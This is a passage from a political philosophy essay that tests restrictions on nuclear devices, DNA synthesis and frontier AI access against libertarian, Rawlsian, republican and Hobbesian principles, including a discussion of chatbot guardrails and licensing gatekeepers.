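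Some libertarians avoid estimating risks by looking at the weapon itself. Rothbard (1963), in *War, Peace, and the State*, observed that an archer or a rifleman can aim at an aggressor alone, but nobody can do this with a nuclear weapon. Block and Block (2000), in *Toward a Universal Libertarian Theory of Gun (Weapon) Control*, conclude that people may own any weapon they could use purely in self-defence, even a bazooka, but not one whose harm must spill over onto bystanders. The amount of spillover depends on how crowded the place is. On their view, if a thousand people lived evenly spaced across Jupiter, each could keep an atomic bomb in the basement, but nobody in a city on Earth may have one, even just to contemplate it as art.

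Other libertarians think this goes too far. In *Property Rights and Gun Control*, Fegley and Dominiak (2021) reject the argument that possession becomes aggression because third parties say they feel threatened. In *Rejoinder to Fegley and Dominiak on Property Rights and Gun Control*, Block (2023) replied that owning a nuclear weapon violates rights in itself. In *Reply to Block on Property Rights and Gun Control*, Fegley and Dominiak (2025) say that he has answered none of their criticisms. They have a point, since a warhead in a basement has not attacked anyone. But a theory that can forbid only aggression must then either stretch the meaning of aggression or let the owner keep the warhead, and both are hard to accept. Freiman, whose argument the Mises Institute disputes, thinks that if arguments from rights would protect private atomic bombs as well as guns, people should debate gun control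 by weighing its costs and benefits.

The rule about aim gives the right answer for warheads but does not cover dual-use tools. Block and Block exempt aircraft, nuclear power stations and laboratories that experiment with deadly viruses because these are not weapons, even though an accident involving any of them could kill indiscriminately. The rule therefore covers a finished pathogen, which is a weapon that nobody can aim, but not a DNA synthesiser or a chatbot, which are laboratory equipment and software. Even an AI model built for hacking might be allowed, since its user can direct an attack at a single target.

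The rule could apply once somebody began to turn the tool into a weapon, but Block and Block have trouble saying when that is. They imagine a nuclear bomb whose trigger lies a mile from the rest of it. A determined person could soon bring the two together, so there is a case for banning the separate parts. But the same reasoning would seem to justify banning stockpiles of copper and zinc, which would be absurd. They find no better answer than the judgement of a reasonable person. The same difficulty arises with DNA, because someone could order a virus as many short fragments, each harmless until a laboratory joins them.

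For unclear cases, Block and Block quote Rothbard's advice to do nothing until the accuser has proved aggression beyond reasonable doubt. This is good advice when a mistake means that one thief goes free, but much worse when the proof might not come until an epidemic has begun.

### Whether access is a basic liberty

Followers of John Rawls would first ask which kind of liberty a restriction limits. Rawls's short list of basic liberties includes freedom of thought and conscience, the political liberties, freedom of association, the liberty and integrity of the person, and the protections of the rule of law. In his view, a state may limit one of these only for the sake of other basic liberties, never just to make people richer. It may limit other freedoms, such as the right to own factories, for ordinary policy reasons.

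Access to a particular technology is not on the list either, and that settles the matter for nuclear devices. DNA synthesis is less simple, because research is closely connected to freedom of thought. But a law that controls who may make certain DNA sequences regulates what scientists do in the laboratory, as laws on explosives and radioactive materials already do. It does not stop them from forming or publishing a theory.

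AI models are the hardest case, because people use them to read, write and organise. A citizen can do all these things without the most capable model, so has no basic right to it, just as a writer has no basic right to one particular printing press. But a law that kept a writer from every press would restrict a basic liberty. If most political argument and everyday learning came to depend on AI, losing all access to it would come close to losing a basic liberty too. It would be sensible to treat access to some capable model as nearly a basic liberty, and access to any particular frontier model as an ordinary freedom.

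Rawls also wanted the political liberties to have roughly equal worth for everyone, whatever their wealth, which counts against some systems of vetted access. If only approved organisations could use frontier models, as Toh and Jain propose, large parties and companies could campaign with tools that ordinary citizens do not have. The state would need a remedy, such as letting citizens' groups apply for access on the same terms. It could still defend restricting access, even where this limits a basic liberty, because people who die in an attack lose all their liberties. But it would need much better evidence of the danger than it needs for a rule about laboratory equipment.

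### Guardrails and the freedom of users

A developer can often prevent a harmful use without excluding the user. In *Technology, liberty, and guardrails*, Kevin Mills (2024) uses "guardrails" to mean restrictions on what a technology will do that are meant to prevent misuse, such as a chatbot's refusal to explain how to make nerve gas. He argues that letting developers add guardrails for any reason they like does not properly respect users' freedom. He accepts guardrails only if they prevent accidental misuse or are a proportionate way to stop people from using the technology to violate the rights of others.

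By this standard, a chatbot may warn a user who is about to mix two cleaning products that give off a toxic gas, and it may refuse to help someone poison a neighbour. It should not refuse to write a crude joke or an essay for a cause the company dislikes. Mills accepts that some misuse of technology is inevitable, and he thinks liberty is worth it.

His argument is weakest in what it demands of the companies. Mill wrote about society's power over the individual, but an AI developer is a private party, and freedom normally includes the freedom not to help. A printer may turn down a pamphlet, and a locksmith may decline to teach lock-picking to a stranger who gives no reason. If developers may block only accidents and violations of rights, they must supply many things they think are wrong.

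Mills has the beginnings of a reply. The Phillipian's *MIT Postdoctoral Associate Kevin Mills Explores Ethics of Moral Guardrails* (2023) reports a talk at a Massachusetts school in which he compared AI with the computers he grew up with in the 1990s, which users could take apart and learn from. Hardly anyone has the data and computing power to build a large model, so a few companies may set the terms on which everybody uses the technology. A customer refused by one locksmith can go to another, but an AI user could not do the same if three or four companies with similar rules supplied every good model. The reply is weaker now that people can download capable open-weight models. So Mills's limits are plausible for a company that dominates its market or a state that orders companies to add guardrails, but less so for a small developer with many competitors.

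They leave plenty of room to act against small-group catastrophes. Mass murder clearly violates rights, so a proportionate guardrail against it easily meets his second condition. A guardrail that blocked 99 of every 100 dangerous uses would reduce the risk as much as cutting access from 10 million people to 100,000, and everyone could keep access to the model.

An attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has a separate 1% chance of getting through, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Better engineering can lower those odds but may not remove the problem. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) shows, for the formal models it studies, that exact enforcement is possible in some cases but that nobody can promise it in general. The paper adds that developers remain responsible for the risk either way. A guardrail therefore works much better with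 something like Mill's register, because a developer that knows who its users are can notice the tenth suspicious attempt and close the account before the hundredth.

### What a liberal would permit

A liberal would let the state ban private nuclear devices outright and without compensation, because a harmless replica would serve any innocent purpose nearly as well.

For DNA synthesis, a liberal would start with the register. Suppliers would record who bought what and why, and would check orders for dangerous sequences before filling them. People who owned machines that make DNA could avoid those checks, so the state could require a licence for machines capable of producing something dangerous. It would then have to give the people it refused another way to do their work. A general rule that only university scientists could buy DNA would have the same fault Mill found in the medical certificate,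 because it would shut out many people with good uses for DNA and slow down the rest.

By default, everyone may use an AI model. The developer may block help with building weapons, keep records of suspicious requests in a few dangerous fields, and open those fields to researchers who identify themselves. The developer may also ban people who have tried to misuse the model. The state may require these measures, but it should not bar the public from a whole model while narrower controls work well enough. If testing showed that a model gave novices a realistic path to mass killing and that its safeguards could not prevent this, a liberal could accept temporarily limiting the model to vetted users and offering everyone else a less dangerous one.

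Open-weight release leaves fewer options, because anyone with a copy can remove the guardrails and nobody keeps a register of who has one. A liberal should let developers publish the weights of most models, for the same reason people may publish chemistry textbooks. But if a model could reliably guide a novice through making a pandemic virus, publishing its weights would be much like publishing the nerve-gas recipe, and the state could forbid it even though most people who downloaded the model would have used it for something harmless.

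## Testing the restriction against republican principles

Liberals ask how much a restriction stops innocent people from doing, while republicans ask who would have power over whom with the restriction and without it. Republicans take their name from the Roman republic, where a free person was someone without a master. Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, pictures someone facing a row of open doors, with a doorkeeper who could shut any of them at will. Berlin would call this person free as long as the doors stay open. Pettit thinks the doorkeeper is in charge even if he never shuts one, because the person gets through only with his permission.

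This is freedom as non-domination, which *Preserving Republican Freedom* (Lovett and Pettit, 2019) defines more exactly. Only a person or an organised group can dominate you, by being able to remove an option, penalise you for choosing it or lie to you about it. A flood that closes a laboratory stops people from working, but it dominates nobody because it has no will.

The power must also be uncontrolled. *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (Simpson 2017) retells Pettit's example of a man who wants to drink less, so he gives a friend the key to his drinks cabinet and asks her to return it only with a day's notice. She interferes with him when she makes him wait, but she is following his instructions, so he loses no freedom.

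Pettit argues that power over someone can limit their freedom even when it is not used. He starts from the point that slaves cannot free themselves by learning to be content, and adds that they should not be able to do so by charming their masters either. A slave who flatters well may do as he likes all his life, but unlike someone with a secure right, he has to keep flattering his master.

Critics answer that the probability of interference explains the example just as well. They think the slave is unfree because masters often become cruel, and that a master who was certain never to interfere would take away little or no freedom. This disagreement matters in practice for dangerous technologies because nobody knows the probabilities.

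### Holding the means of mass killing

Suppose a biologist keeps in her freezer a virus that could kill millions of people. She is gentle and has no wish to use it, but nobody could stop her if she changed her mind. Someone who thinks only interference reduces freedom would restrict her only because of the risk, since she interferes with no one. A republican would also object that millions of people already depend on her goodwill. Anyone who holds the means of mass killing dominates everyone they could kill, so a state that protects its citizens from private domination has a reason to take the virus away, however good her character.

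This argument needs less evidence than the argument from risk, which depends on how many people want a catastrophe and how likely they are to succeed. Republicans can largely ignore the number of people who want one, which Bostrom had to guess.

Republicans cannot ignore how likely someone is to acquire a dangerous capability. Simpson quotes Pettit's condition that a power must be "more or less ready to be exercised", so nobody dominates you just because they might one day develop superhuman strength. The owner of a working warhead meets this condition. The owner of a DNA synthesiser would still need a design, materials and laboratory skill, and someone with only a chatbot would also need the synthesiser. How far such people threaten anyone's freedom depends on how likely they are to acquire what they lack, so republicans need the evidence from laboratory trials as much as anybody else does.

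Motives also matter to some extent. Pettit thinks people dominate others more when they have less to lose by interfering. The biologist has a lot to lose by releasing a virus that might kill her own family, so the virus gives her less power over her neighbours than a weapon she could aim. The apocalyptic residual consists of people whom that risk would not deter.

A kitchen knife also gives its owner the power to kill, but republicans do not want to ban knives. Lovett and Pettit accept that total protection is impossible. They use what Pettit calls the eyeball test, under which people have enough protection if they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. The police and courts can usually give people that much security against knives, because an attacker can hurt only a few people before somebody stops him, but they could not give it against a neighbour with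 a pandemic virus.

Whether giving everyone the same weapon would prevent domination depends on what domination means. MacRae's *Does domination require unequal power?* discusses a "Wild West" case from Andreas Schmidt's *Domination without Inequality?* (2018), in which everybody carries a gun, whoever shoots first almost certainly kills, and nobody punishes or avenges the death. Everybody there has equal power. If domination means having more power than someone else, nobody dominates anybody, but if it means having unchecked power over someone, everybody does. Schmidt argues that it is a mistake to look only at inequalities of power.

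Some philosophers do think inequality is the real problem. According to Simpson, Niko Kolodny holds that the relation between master and slave is wrong because one ranks below the other. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, replies to a critic who would replace non-domination with an ideal of this kind. The choice between the two ideals matters here because supporters of open access often say that it stops anyone from getting ahead of everyone else. If each household had its own pandemic virus, nobody would be anybody's inferior, but everyone would live at the mercy of the least stable household. Someone who cares only about rank could still object that people would die, but would then need to estimate the risk, as liberals do. Schmidt's view explains more directly why equal access to such a weapon would not be reassuring.

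Pettit thinks people need this protection only in the basic liberties, which are choices that everybody can make at the same time and still enjoy. Driving on whichever side of the road you like is not a basic liberty, and neither is keeping a pandemic virus, since one person's use of it could end everyone else's choices. Using a chatbot for ordinary purposes easily meets the definition. Pettit adds that the list of basic liberties will vary with a society's technology, so he could agree with a follower of Rawls that some access to AI may come to belong on it.

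### The gatekeeper's power over applicants

To keep the virus out of private freezers, the state needs inspectors and licences, which give officials power over who may have it. Pettit distinguishes public domination, by the state, from private domination, by other people and companies. He thinks a state dominates people if its officials can make and apply laws as they please. He does not think it dominates them simply by existing, because nobody designed the worldwide system of states that leaves people nowhere else to live.

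An official who can admit or refuse anyone to an advanced AI model, without giving reasons or answering to anybody, dominates every applicant. This includes those she admits, because she could change her mind tomorrow. A professor who depends on the model for her research would be wise not to criticise the official's agency in public. The official could refuse her access, attach a burdensome condition, or give her a weaker version of the model while telling her it was the full one. Pettit counts all three as interference, and the last is especially hard to fight because the victim does not know about it.

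Pettit's remedy is to put officials under the control of the people they govern. He proposes a "tough-luck test": people who dislike a decision should have reason to think that they were unlucky under a fair system, rather than that somebody powerful was hostile or indifferent to them. Meeting it takes several kinds of control, which a licensing law could include:

| Pettit's kind of control | What it does | What a licensing law would need |
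|---|---|---|
| Disciplinary | Limits what officials can do in the first place | Published criteria that all sides accept as relevant, such as whether a laboratory is secure, and never the applicant's politics |
| Contestatory | Lets people challenge what officials have done | Written reasons, an appeal to an independent court, and public figures on who gets refused |
| Selectional | Lets people decide who holds office | A legislature that voters can remove, with power over the agency's head and rules |

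The gatekeeper can be appointed rather than elected. Pettit prefers appointed bodies for narrow tasks where the public interest is clear, such as setting interest rates, because elections would tempt the people in charge to please their supporters. Licensing work on dangerous viruses seems to be such a task. Deciding how many people should use frontier AI fits this description less well, because citizens disagree about both the facts and what they want from the technology. The legislature should therefore set the main limits on AI itself.

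Secrecy is a bigger problem for this scheme than expertise. An applicant cannot challenge evidence she has never seen, and the agency may be right that publishing it would help an attacker. A judge with security clearance could examine the evidence for her. This is much better than no review, but she still could not explain an innocent fact that the judge found suspicious.

Calling any of this control also raises a philosophical difficulty. Simpson agrees with Kolodny and others that one vote among millions gives a citizen almost no control over the result. Pettit answers that nobody can fairly demand more than an equal share, since a larger one would let them dominate their fellow citizens. This defends equal votes well, but it does not make each share any larger. An appeal is different because a single applicant with a good case can win it, so the right to contest a decision is worth far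 more than the right to vote to someone the agency has refused.

This is even more important for foreigners. A researcher in Nairobi whom an American agency bars from an AI model has no vote in the United States, and members of Congress could pass a law that singles out people like her without losing their seats. Pettit thinks peoples, like citizens, should be free from domination by one another. The agency could still give her reasons for its decision and let her appeal it.

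A secret blacklist fails these standards, and so does a licence that a minister can cancel without explanation. Both would fail even if the officials meant well, because on the republican view a person under a master's arbitrary power is unfree even when the master is kind.

### Companies and algorithms as doorkeepers

Companies control most people's access to AI. Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, argues that advertising and social media algorithms already dominate their users, who lack what Pettit once called "antipower", the ability to exercise power in return. In his example, a man shopping online for an engagement ring has to browse in private mode so that advertisements on the couple's other devices do not spoil the surprise. Nobody has interfered with him, but he has changed his behaviour because of what the algorithm could do. An AI company that can close any account at will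 has similar power over people who need their accounts for work.

Republicans have long argued that workers whose employers can dismiss them at will should have legal rights and be allowed to form unions. The law could likewise require a large AI company to give notice and reasons before cutting off a customer, except in emergencies, and let customers sue together. Hamilton doubts that national law is enough, because the companies operate across borders and change their products faster than regulators can respond. He also rejects the legal writer Jamie Susskind's proposal to hold algorithms to the moral standards of each democratic community, because imposing the majority's standards may itself be a way of dominating some members of the community.

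Automation could also reduce domination. Hamilton discusses an argument by Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram that algorithms have no will of their own, leave less to officials' discretion and are not affected by hunger. If a program checked every DNA order against the same list of dangerous sequences, no clerk could favour a friend. But the list would still reflect the will of the people who wrote it. Sparks and Jayaram accept this, and say that citizens must have equal influence over the officials behind an algorithm. So a supplier could let software make the first decision, but a customer should be able to appeal to a person who can overrule the software.

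### Whether an armed public keeps the state in check

Courts and elections work only while the government obeys rulings and accepts results. Pettit therefore relies in the end on the people's readiness to resist through protest, civil disobedience and, in the extreme case, revolution. Some Americans conclude that citizens need guns to keep their government honest, and a similar argument could be made for letting everyone have powerful AI.

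Rifles can be useful against a government with a modern army, because the army may not fight. During the Ukrainian revolution of 2014, the deputy head of the army resigned rather than see it drawn into the conflict, and the government relied on police units instead. The police abandoned Kyiv after days of killing, largely because they feared that protesters were about to receive guns from captured armouries. A government that expects armed resistance might also behave better to begin with.

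Even so, Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan calculated that between 1900 and 2006, non-violent movements to change a regime succeeded more than twice as often as violent ones. Non-violent movements attract people who cannot or will not fight, and governments find it harder to justify crushing them. Armed groups may also rise against a government that is not tyrannical. A few thousand people willing to assassinate officials could frighten an elected government into giving way, and would then have far more influence than the equal share Pettit allows each citizen.

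The argument for guns is better when they are a defence against private violence that the state permits. In 1957 the Ku Klux Klan was driving convoys through the Black neighbourhoods of Monroe, North Carolina. In October a convoy with a police escort approached the house of a local civil rights leader. Armed neighbours fired on it, the Klansmen fled, and the city council banned the convoys. The guns protected people whom the police would not protect, and helped them keep campaigning peacefully.

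This argument supports guns for people under threat much more than it supports guns for everyone. The philosopher Jeff McMahan, quoted in the Daily Herald's *The new gun rights*, thinks citizens are all less secure when most of them can kill anyone nearby in an instant than when only a democratically accountable police force has guns. But in Monroe, the police were not accountable to the people who needed their protection.

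Neither argument extends to weapons of mass killing. The guards in Monroe could fire at a convoy and stop when it turned back, but nobody can do that with a virus. A rebel who threatened to release one might deter a tyrant, but could just as easily threaten a fairly elected government, which would give one person a veto over millions of fellow citizens.

AI is harder to judge, because resistance depends on much more than weapons. People use AI to find information, protect their computers and organise, and a public without it would be worse at holding a government to account. But AI could also remove the check that mattered most in Ukraine, a government's dependence on soldiers and police officers who may refuse to obey. If machines could do their work, the government would need far fewer people to cooperate, and private rifles or chatbots would not make up for the loss of that check.

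Republicans should therefore object to a rule that kept frontier AI from the public while letting the executive use it freely. A better rule would limit what the executive may do with the model, and give courts, legislators, journalists and opposition parties good enough access to act as a check on it. Giving everyone the model's most dangerous abilities would be a poor remedy, because it would add domination by private groups to domination by the state. Groups that the police neglect, as they neglected the campaigners in Monroe, would also have a strong claim to AI that helps them defend their computers.

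### The objection that some group could always combine

Simpson thinks Pettit's reliance on popular resistance makes republican freedom impossible. If the people could not overpower the state, the state would dominate them. But a people strong enough to overpower the state could also overpower any individual, so either the state or the people would dominate each person.

Simpson supports this with a story about three masters and a slave. No master is strong enough to harm the slave alone, but any two could do it together. All three happen to be kind. A defender of Pettit might say that the slave is free, because no single person has power over him. Simpson replies that groups can have powers that none of their members has. Holidaymakers may be able to save a swimmer by forming a chain, although none could do it alone. Pettit needs such powers, since no individual can carry out a revolution.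 But if the people together have the power to resist the state, then the masters together have the power to attack the slave, and he still depends on their goodwill.

Everyone who lives among other people is in the slave's position to some degree. Simpson describes an Indian village where the upper castes once attacked Dalits, the people at the bottom of the caste system, for using the common well. The villagers have since given up their prejudice, and a Dalit now draws water without fear. Only the villagers' consciences protect him, and Pettit does not accept the conscience of the powerful as a safeguard. Simpson concludes that freedom must always rest partly on other people's virtue. Kolodny has raised related objections. *Domination and Enforcement* treats Simpson's argument as an important challenge to the coherence of the ideal of non-domination.

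Pettit replies that the people's power does not threaten individuals, because the people could gather the general support they need only for complaints against the government. Lovett and Pettit's account of joint action helps to explain this limit. They say that a crowd or a boycott has at most an "episodic will", because its members can act together only where their aims happen to coincide. Millions of people may therefore be able to unite against a dictator but not against one blameless neighbour.

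This answer is reasonable for the people as a whole, but a lynch mob does not need general support. Against smaller groups, republicans have to rely on the law and accept incomplete protection as enough. That makes their ideal possible by making it less strict. Moen (2023) argues in *Freedom and its unavoidable trade-off* that republicans leave the required amount of protection too vague to settle whether anyone could have it.

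An access restriction can be worthwhile even if Simpson is right, because technology changes how many people must combine to do harm. Suppose that one of the three masters turns cruel and needs at least one of the others to join him in attacking the slave. If each of the others has an independent one-in-ten chance of joining, the chance of an attack is 1 − 0.9², or 19%. If each master had a weapon that let him act alone, the chance would be 100%. Lovett and Pettit say that protection should be judged by how likely people are to escape interference when somebody wants to interfere. A restriction may be able to ensure that killing millions still takes the cooperation of many people, even though no law can stop people from ever combining against a victim.

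The same reasoning applies to the gatekeeper. If one official could suspend an applicant for a few days, but only a second, independent official could make the suspension permanent, an official with a personal grudge could do much less damage, and officials could still respond quickly to a real emergency.

### Restraint without a single ruler

Citizens can control a gatekeeper inside their own state, but viruses and AI models cross borders. The political theorist Daniel Deudney developed a republican theory of security for such dangers in his book *Bounding Power* (2007). As Inoguchi (2008) explains in a review of the book, anarchy is the absence of authority, hierarchy is order through subordination, and Deudney's alternative is "negarchy", in which people or states restrain one another. Deudney thinks security requires avoiding both anarchy and unchecked hierarchy, because neighbours can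 kill you under anarchy and a ruler can kill you under an unchecked hierarchy.

The size of the area that needs a common government depends partly on weapons. Mountains and oceans were once natural barriers to violence. As weapons gained range and destructive power, small states could no longer protect their people, and larger states replaced them. Nuclear missiles then left even continent-sized states unable to protect their people.

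In *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security*, Deudney warns that nuclear weapons could leak from states to cults, gangs or revolutionaries. He has called the spread of such destructive power to almost anyone "omniviolence". He also warns that fighting terrorism erodes individual rights, an effect he calls "liberty fallout". A state that escapes the anarchy of armed groups can therefore become too hierarchical at home.

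He proposes that states control the weapons jointly, without creating a world ruler. States would dismantle their nuclear weapons and inspect one another, and no country or international body would have any ready to use. They would keep the means to rebuild them in isolated, heavily defended sites, so anyone who wanted to start a nuclear war would first need time to rebuild the weapons. This plan is easier to carry out because all the world's bomb material would roughly fill a school gymnasium and gives off radiation that instruments can detect. Guarding it closely would reduce the need to watch ordinary people. Genetic sequences and AI models lack these advantages, because anyone who has the file can copy it and the copy gives off no radiation to detect.

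Craig argues in *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma* that mutual restraint is not enough. A few hidden missiles could decide a war, so no great power will disarm unless it is certain that the others have done so. In 1946 the United States considered handing its atomic weapons to an international agency, but its military chiefs thought that even a 99% guarantee against cheating was too weak. The Soviet Union expected the Americans to run the agency. Craig concludes that only a world state with a monopoly on these weapons could give every country the certainty it needs. He admits that such a state might become a tyranny, but he would rather look for ways to prevent that than rely on a looser union that he thinks cannot work.

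Craig gives good reasons to doubt that the great powers would join Deudney's union, but those powers have at least as much reason to refuse a world state. He says they would have to compromise because the danger threatens them all, but that is equally an argument for the union. A world state would also be the most dangerous gatekeeper, because anyone it mistreated would have no other country to go to.

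Partial cooperation between countries is more useful against small groups than against rival states. One hidden arsenal could defeat a disarmament treaty, but every country that controls its own laboratories reduces the number of people who could make a pandemic virus, even if some countries do nothing. Many states that could have built nuclear weapons have chosen not to have them, without a world government to force them. A democracy can therefore begin licensing dangerous work at home and invite other countries to inspect the licensing, though it will remain exposed as long as someone can order a pandemic virus from a supplier abroad.

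## Testing the restriction against the state's duty to protect

Liberals and republicans mostly ask what a state may do to keep people away from a dangerous technology. Someone who lost a child to a virus that the government could have kept out of private hands would ask why it had failed to act. Thomas Hobbes thought the state's whole authority depended on protecting people. In *Leviathan*, published in 1651 after years of civil war in England, he argued that people without a government fear one another because even the weakest person can kill the strongest by stealth or with help. To escape that fear, they agree to obey a sovereign, either a monarch or an assembly, in return for protection.

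### Obedience in return for protection

In *Of the Liberty of Subjects*, a chapter of *Leviathan*, Hobbes says that people owe obedience only while the sovereign is able to protect them, because nobody can give up the right to defend themselves when no one else can protect them. Suppose anyone with a year's training could kill a million people, and no police force could stop them. Citizens would again be at one another's mercy, as they were before government, and Hobbes's reason for obeying the sovereign would be gone.

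One successful attack would not end citizens' obligation to obey. A government that failed to stop it might still protect them from robbers and invaders, and they would need the government even more during an epidemic. The duty to protect also leaves the government free to choose how it protects people. If stockpiled vaccines would protect them as well as a ban on the technology, Hobbes's argument gives no reason to prefer the ban.

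Hobbes adds that if a sovereign grants people a liberty that leaves the sovereign unable to keep them safe, the grant is void. On this view, a constitutional right to own weapons could not cover a pandemic virus, however the right was worded. A liberty that only made protection harder would still stand. But the sovereign also judges what protection requires, so a government could cancel almost any right by declaring that the right made protection impossible.

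Individuals keep few rights against such a state. They may resist anyone who comes to kill them, even after a just conviction, and they need not confess to a crime unless the sovereign promises a pardon. They may disobey an order to go without food or medicine they need to live, so a patient could defy a restriction that denied them a life-saving drug. Every other liberty lasts only until the sovereign makes a law against it. An amateur biologist could sue an agency that refused her a licence in breach of existing law, but she could do nothing if the sovereign based the refusal on its power alone.

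Hobbes thought a sovereign had every right to act against people who had done nothing wrong, since each subject authorises whatever the sovereign does. He applied this to the ancient Athenians, who could vote to banish a citizen for ten years because of the harm he might do, without accusing him of anything. They once banished Aristides, who was famous for being just. John Locke replied in 1689 that people would be foolish to protect themselves from polecats and foxes by letting lions devour them. A ruler who can banish or kill anyone is also a danger, and often a greater one than the neighbours are.

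In *Emergencies in Sober Hobbesianism*, Sorell grants that Hobbes seems an unlikely source for a theory of emergency powers in a modern liberal democracy. A democracy can still agree with Hobbes that a state has no claim to obedience if it cannot protect people, while rejecting his view that a state may do whatever it likes as long as it protects them.

### Whether security can enlarge liberty

In *The Future of Violence* (2015), the legal scholars Benjamin Wittes and Gabriella Blum argue that technology is giving individuals a power to harm large groups that only states used to have, and that governments will lose their legitimacy if they can no longer protect people from it. Hobbes pictured one powerful state ruling many weak people. Wittes and Blum call the new situation "many-to-many", because anyone may be able to attack anyone else, and companies and private citizens share the work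 of defence.

Wittes and Blum remain confident in the state and want it to have greater powers of surveillance, according to American University's *The Future of Violence Book Review*. They also want more international regulation, and help for weak states that cannot yet police their own people. This is sensible, since an attacker can order materials in one country and use them in another. But if the state really were powerless to protect people, giving it more power would reduce liberty without improving safety. Their argument works only where a state cannot protect people with its present powers and could do so with new ones, and a government has to show that a particular restriction meets both conditions. A critical review, also called *The Future of Violence*, adds that a greater capacity for evil need not lead to more evil, which repeats the objection from motive.

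Wittes also disputes that more security must mean less freedom, according to *All Cybersecurity All the Time Part II*, CIMA's report on a public discussion of the book. His earlier Brookings essay, *Against a Crude Balance*, calls the relation a "hostile symbiosis", meaning that each depends on the other and can also destroy it. People who are afraid to leave home during an epidemic have lost a good deal of freedom, even if no law keeps them indoors. A passage from the book in A Sense of Place Magazine's *Confronting A New Age of Threat* goes further, describing privacy and security as often largely the same thing. That is true when a hacker steals medical records, but much less so when a government wants to read those records to find the hacker.

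Whether a restriction increases liberty overall depends on how much liberty it protects and how much it takes away. Suppose an epidemic would confine 60 million people to their homes for 100 days, or 6 billion days in all. If each user of an AI model has a one in 100 million chance a year of causing it, cutting access from 10 million people to 100,000 lowers the ten-year risk from 63% to 1%, which prevents about 3.7 billion days of confinement on average. It also deprives 9.9 million people of the model for ten years, or about 36 billion days in all. The restriction then increases liberty if a day's confinement is more than about ten times as bad as a day without the model, which is easy to believe. If the yearly chance per user is one in a trillion, confinement would have to be about 60,000 times as bad.

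### The trade-off thesis and the courts

The law professors Posner and Vermeule (2007), in *Terror in the Balance*, wrote about American policy after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and they think liberty and security do conflict once a government has made all the easy improvements. Vermeule (2014), in *Security and Liberty*, describes a frontier like the ones economists draw. A government can change a policy below the frontier to improve both liberty and security. For example, software that checks DNA orders faster and more accurately than clerks do would save customers time and catch more dangerous orders. Once a policy is on the frontier, any increase in security reduces liberty. The cases in which Wittes and Blum find that security enlarges liberty fit this picture because they lie below the frontier.

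Posner and Vermeule then argue that the government should choose the point on the frontier that does the most good. When a threat grows, extra security becomes more valuable, so liberty should shrink, then expand again once the threat passes. They think judges cannot improve on the executive's choice in an emergency, because they know less about the danger and act more slowly. They conclude that courts should let the executive use any measure whose benefits outweigh its harms.

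The frontier is hard to dispute because it is nearly true by definition. Posner and Vermeule's argument depends much more on what they assume about the government. Opinio Juris' *Online Symposium* (2007) explains that a "rational" and "well-functioning" government makes no systematic errors, aims at the welfare of the whole polity, and is as willing to restore liberty after an emergency as it was to restrict it. A court would have little to add to the decisions of such a government.

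Governments that restrict dangerous technology will struggle to fit this description. Officials correct systematic errors by seeing how their decisions turn out, but they would expect a year without a catastrophe whether the restriction was essential or useless. A government that cares for its whole polity may still ignore the foreign researchers it shuts out. The third condition is the most doubtful, because knowledge of how to make a virus does not end as a war does. Posner and Vermeule's case for deference assumes that emergencies are temporary, so it offers little support for a restriction that may last for decades.

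Courts can also help when a policy is below the frontier. Suppose an agency bars everyone whose name resembles one on a list of suspects. A judge who ordered it to check dates of birth would restore liberty to innocent people without reducing security. A critical review, also titled *Terror in the Balance*, accepts for the sake of argument that counterterrorism officials are as well-intentioned as officials in any other agency. It concludes that judges should then make sure that each counterterrorism measure is reasonable, as they do for other agencies' measures. This modest role does not require a judge to know more about viruses than the agency's scientists do.

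### Whose liberty and whose security

In his 2003 essay *Security and Liberty: The Image of Balance*, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron criticizes the idea of balancing liberty against security, mainly because the people who lose liberty may be different from the people who gain security. Politicians often speak of this balance as though one person owned both and could decide how much of each to have.

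A *Book Review* of his later collection *Torture, Terror, and Trade-Offs* illustrates the point with airport security. Most passengers give up some privacy at the security gate in the hope of a safer flight, so the loss and the gain fall on the same people. But soon after the 2001 attacks, American authorities detained many men of Arab descent without probable cause so that other people could feel safe.

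A filter that stops every user of an AI model from getting help with a pandemic virus is like the airport gate, while a rule that bars researchers born in certain countries is like the detentions. A vote is poor evidence that such a rule is fair, because a measure that made 99% of voters slightly safer and ended the careers of the other 1% would probably win easily. Legislators would have better reason to think a restriction is worthwhile if it also applied to their own families.

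The gain in security may also be uneven. Suppose a developer gives a model that finds software flaws only to large companies, so they can repair their systems before criminals get similar tools. The companies' customers become safer, but a small hospital without access to the model may become the easiest target left. Waldron adds that people need security against their own government as well as against terrorists. A strict licensing law might make a chemist from an unpopular minority a little safer from poison gas but much less safe from a hostile official.

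Waldron also asks whether the promised security is real. After an attack, people want their government to do something, and taking liberty from a suspect group can satisfy them whether or not it prevents the next attack. A state that closed an AI model to the public while an equally capable open-weight model remained free to download would reduce people's freedom for almost no gain in security. Officials who propose a restriction should therefore be able to describe an attack that it would stop.

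Defenders of security can answer some of this well with the philosopher Henry Shue's idea that a right is "basic" if people need it to enjoy any other right. Security seems to qualify, because someone who expects to die for speaking does not really enjoy free speech. Waldron (2009), in *Security as a Basic Right (After 9/11)*, takes this possibility seriously, since rights that are worth nothing without security could hardly outweigh it. But people in cities with ordinary crime rates do vote, publish and worship. Once people have the level of security they need to do these things, Shue's argument gives no special priority to having more. His argument also applies equally to security against arrest for no reason.

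It is also unclear what "security" covers. Waldron (2006), in *Safety and Security*, finds shortcomings in defining it as physical safety alone, and considers including protection against economic loss and protection of people's way of life. If that broader definition is right, a government that kept everyone alive by closing most laboratories would still have failed to protect part of their security. Vermeule dismisses critics who treat liberty as part of security, or security as part of liberty. He has a point, because the laboratories stay closed whichever value we say has been lost. Macdonald (2009), in *The unbalanced imagery of anti-terrorism policy*, distinguishes the trade-off thesis from the image of a pair of scales and thinks both are flawed. A government can do without both if it states who will lose what, and which attack the restriction is likely to prevent.

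### Privacy in a world of powerful individuals

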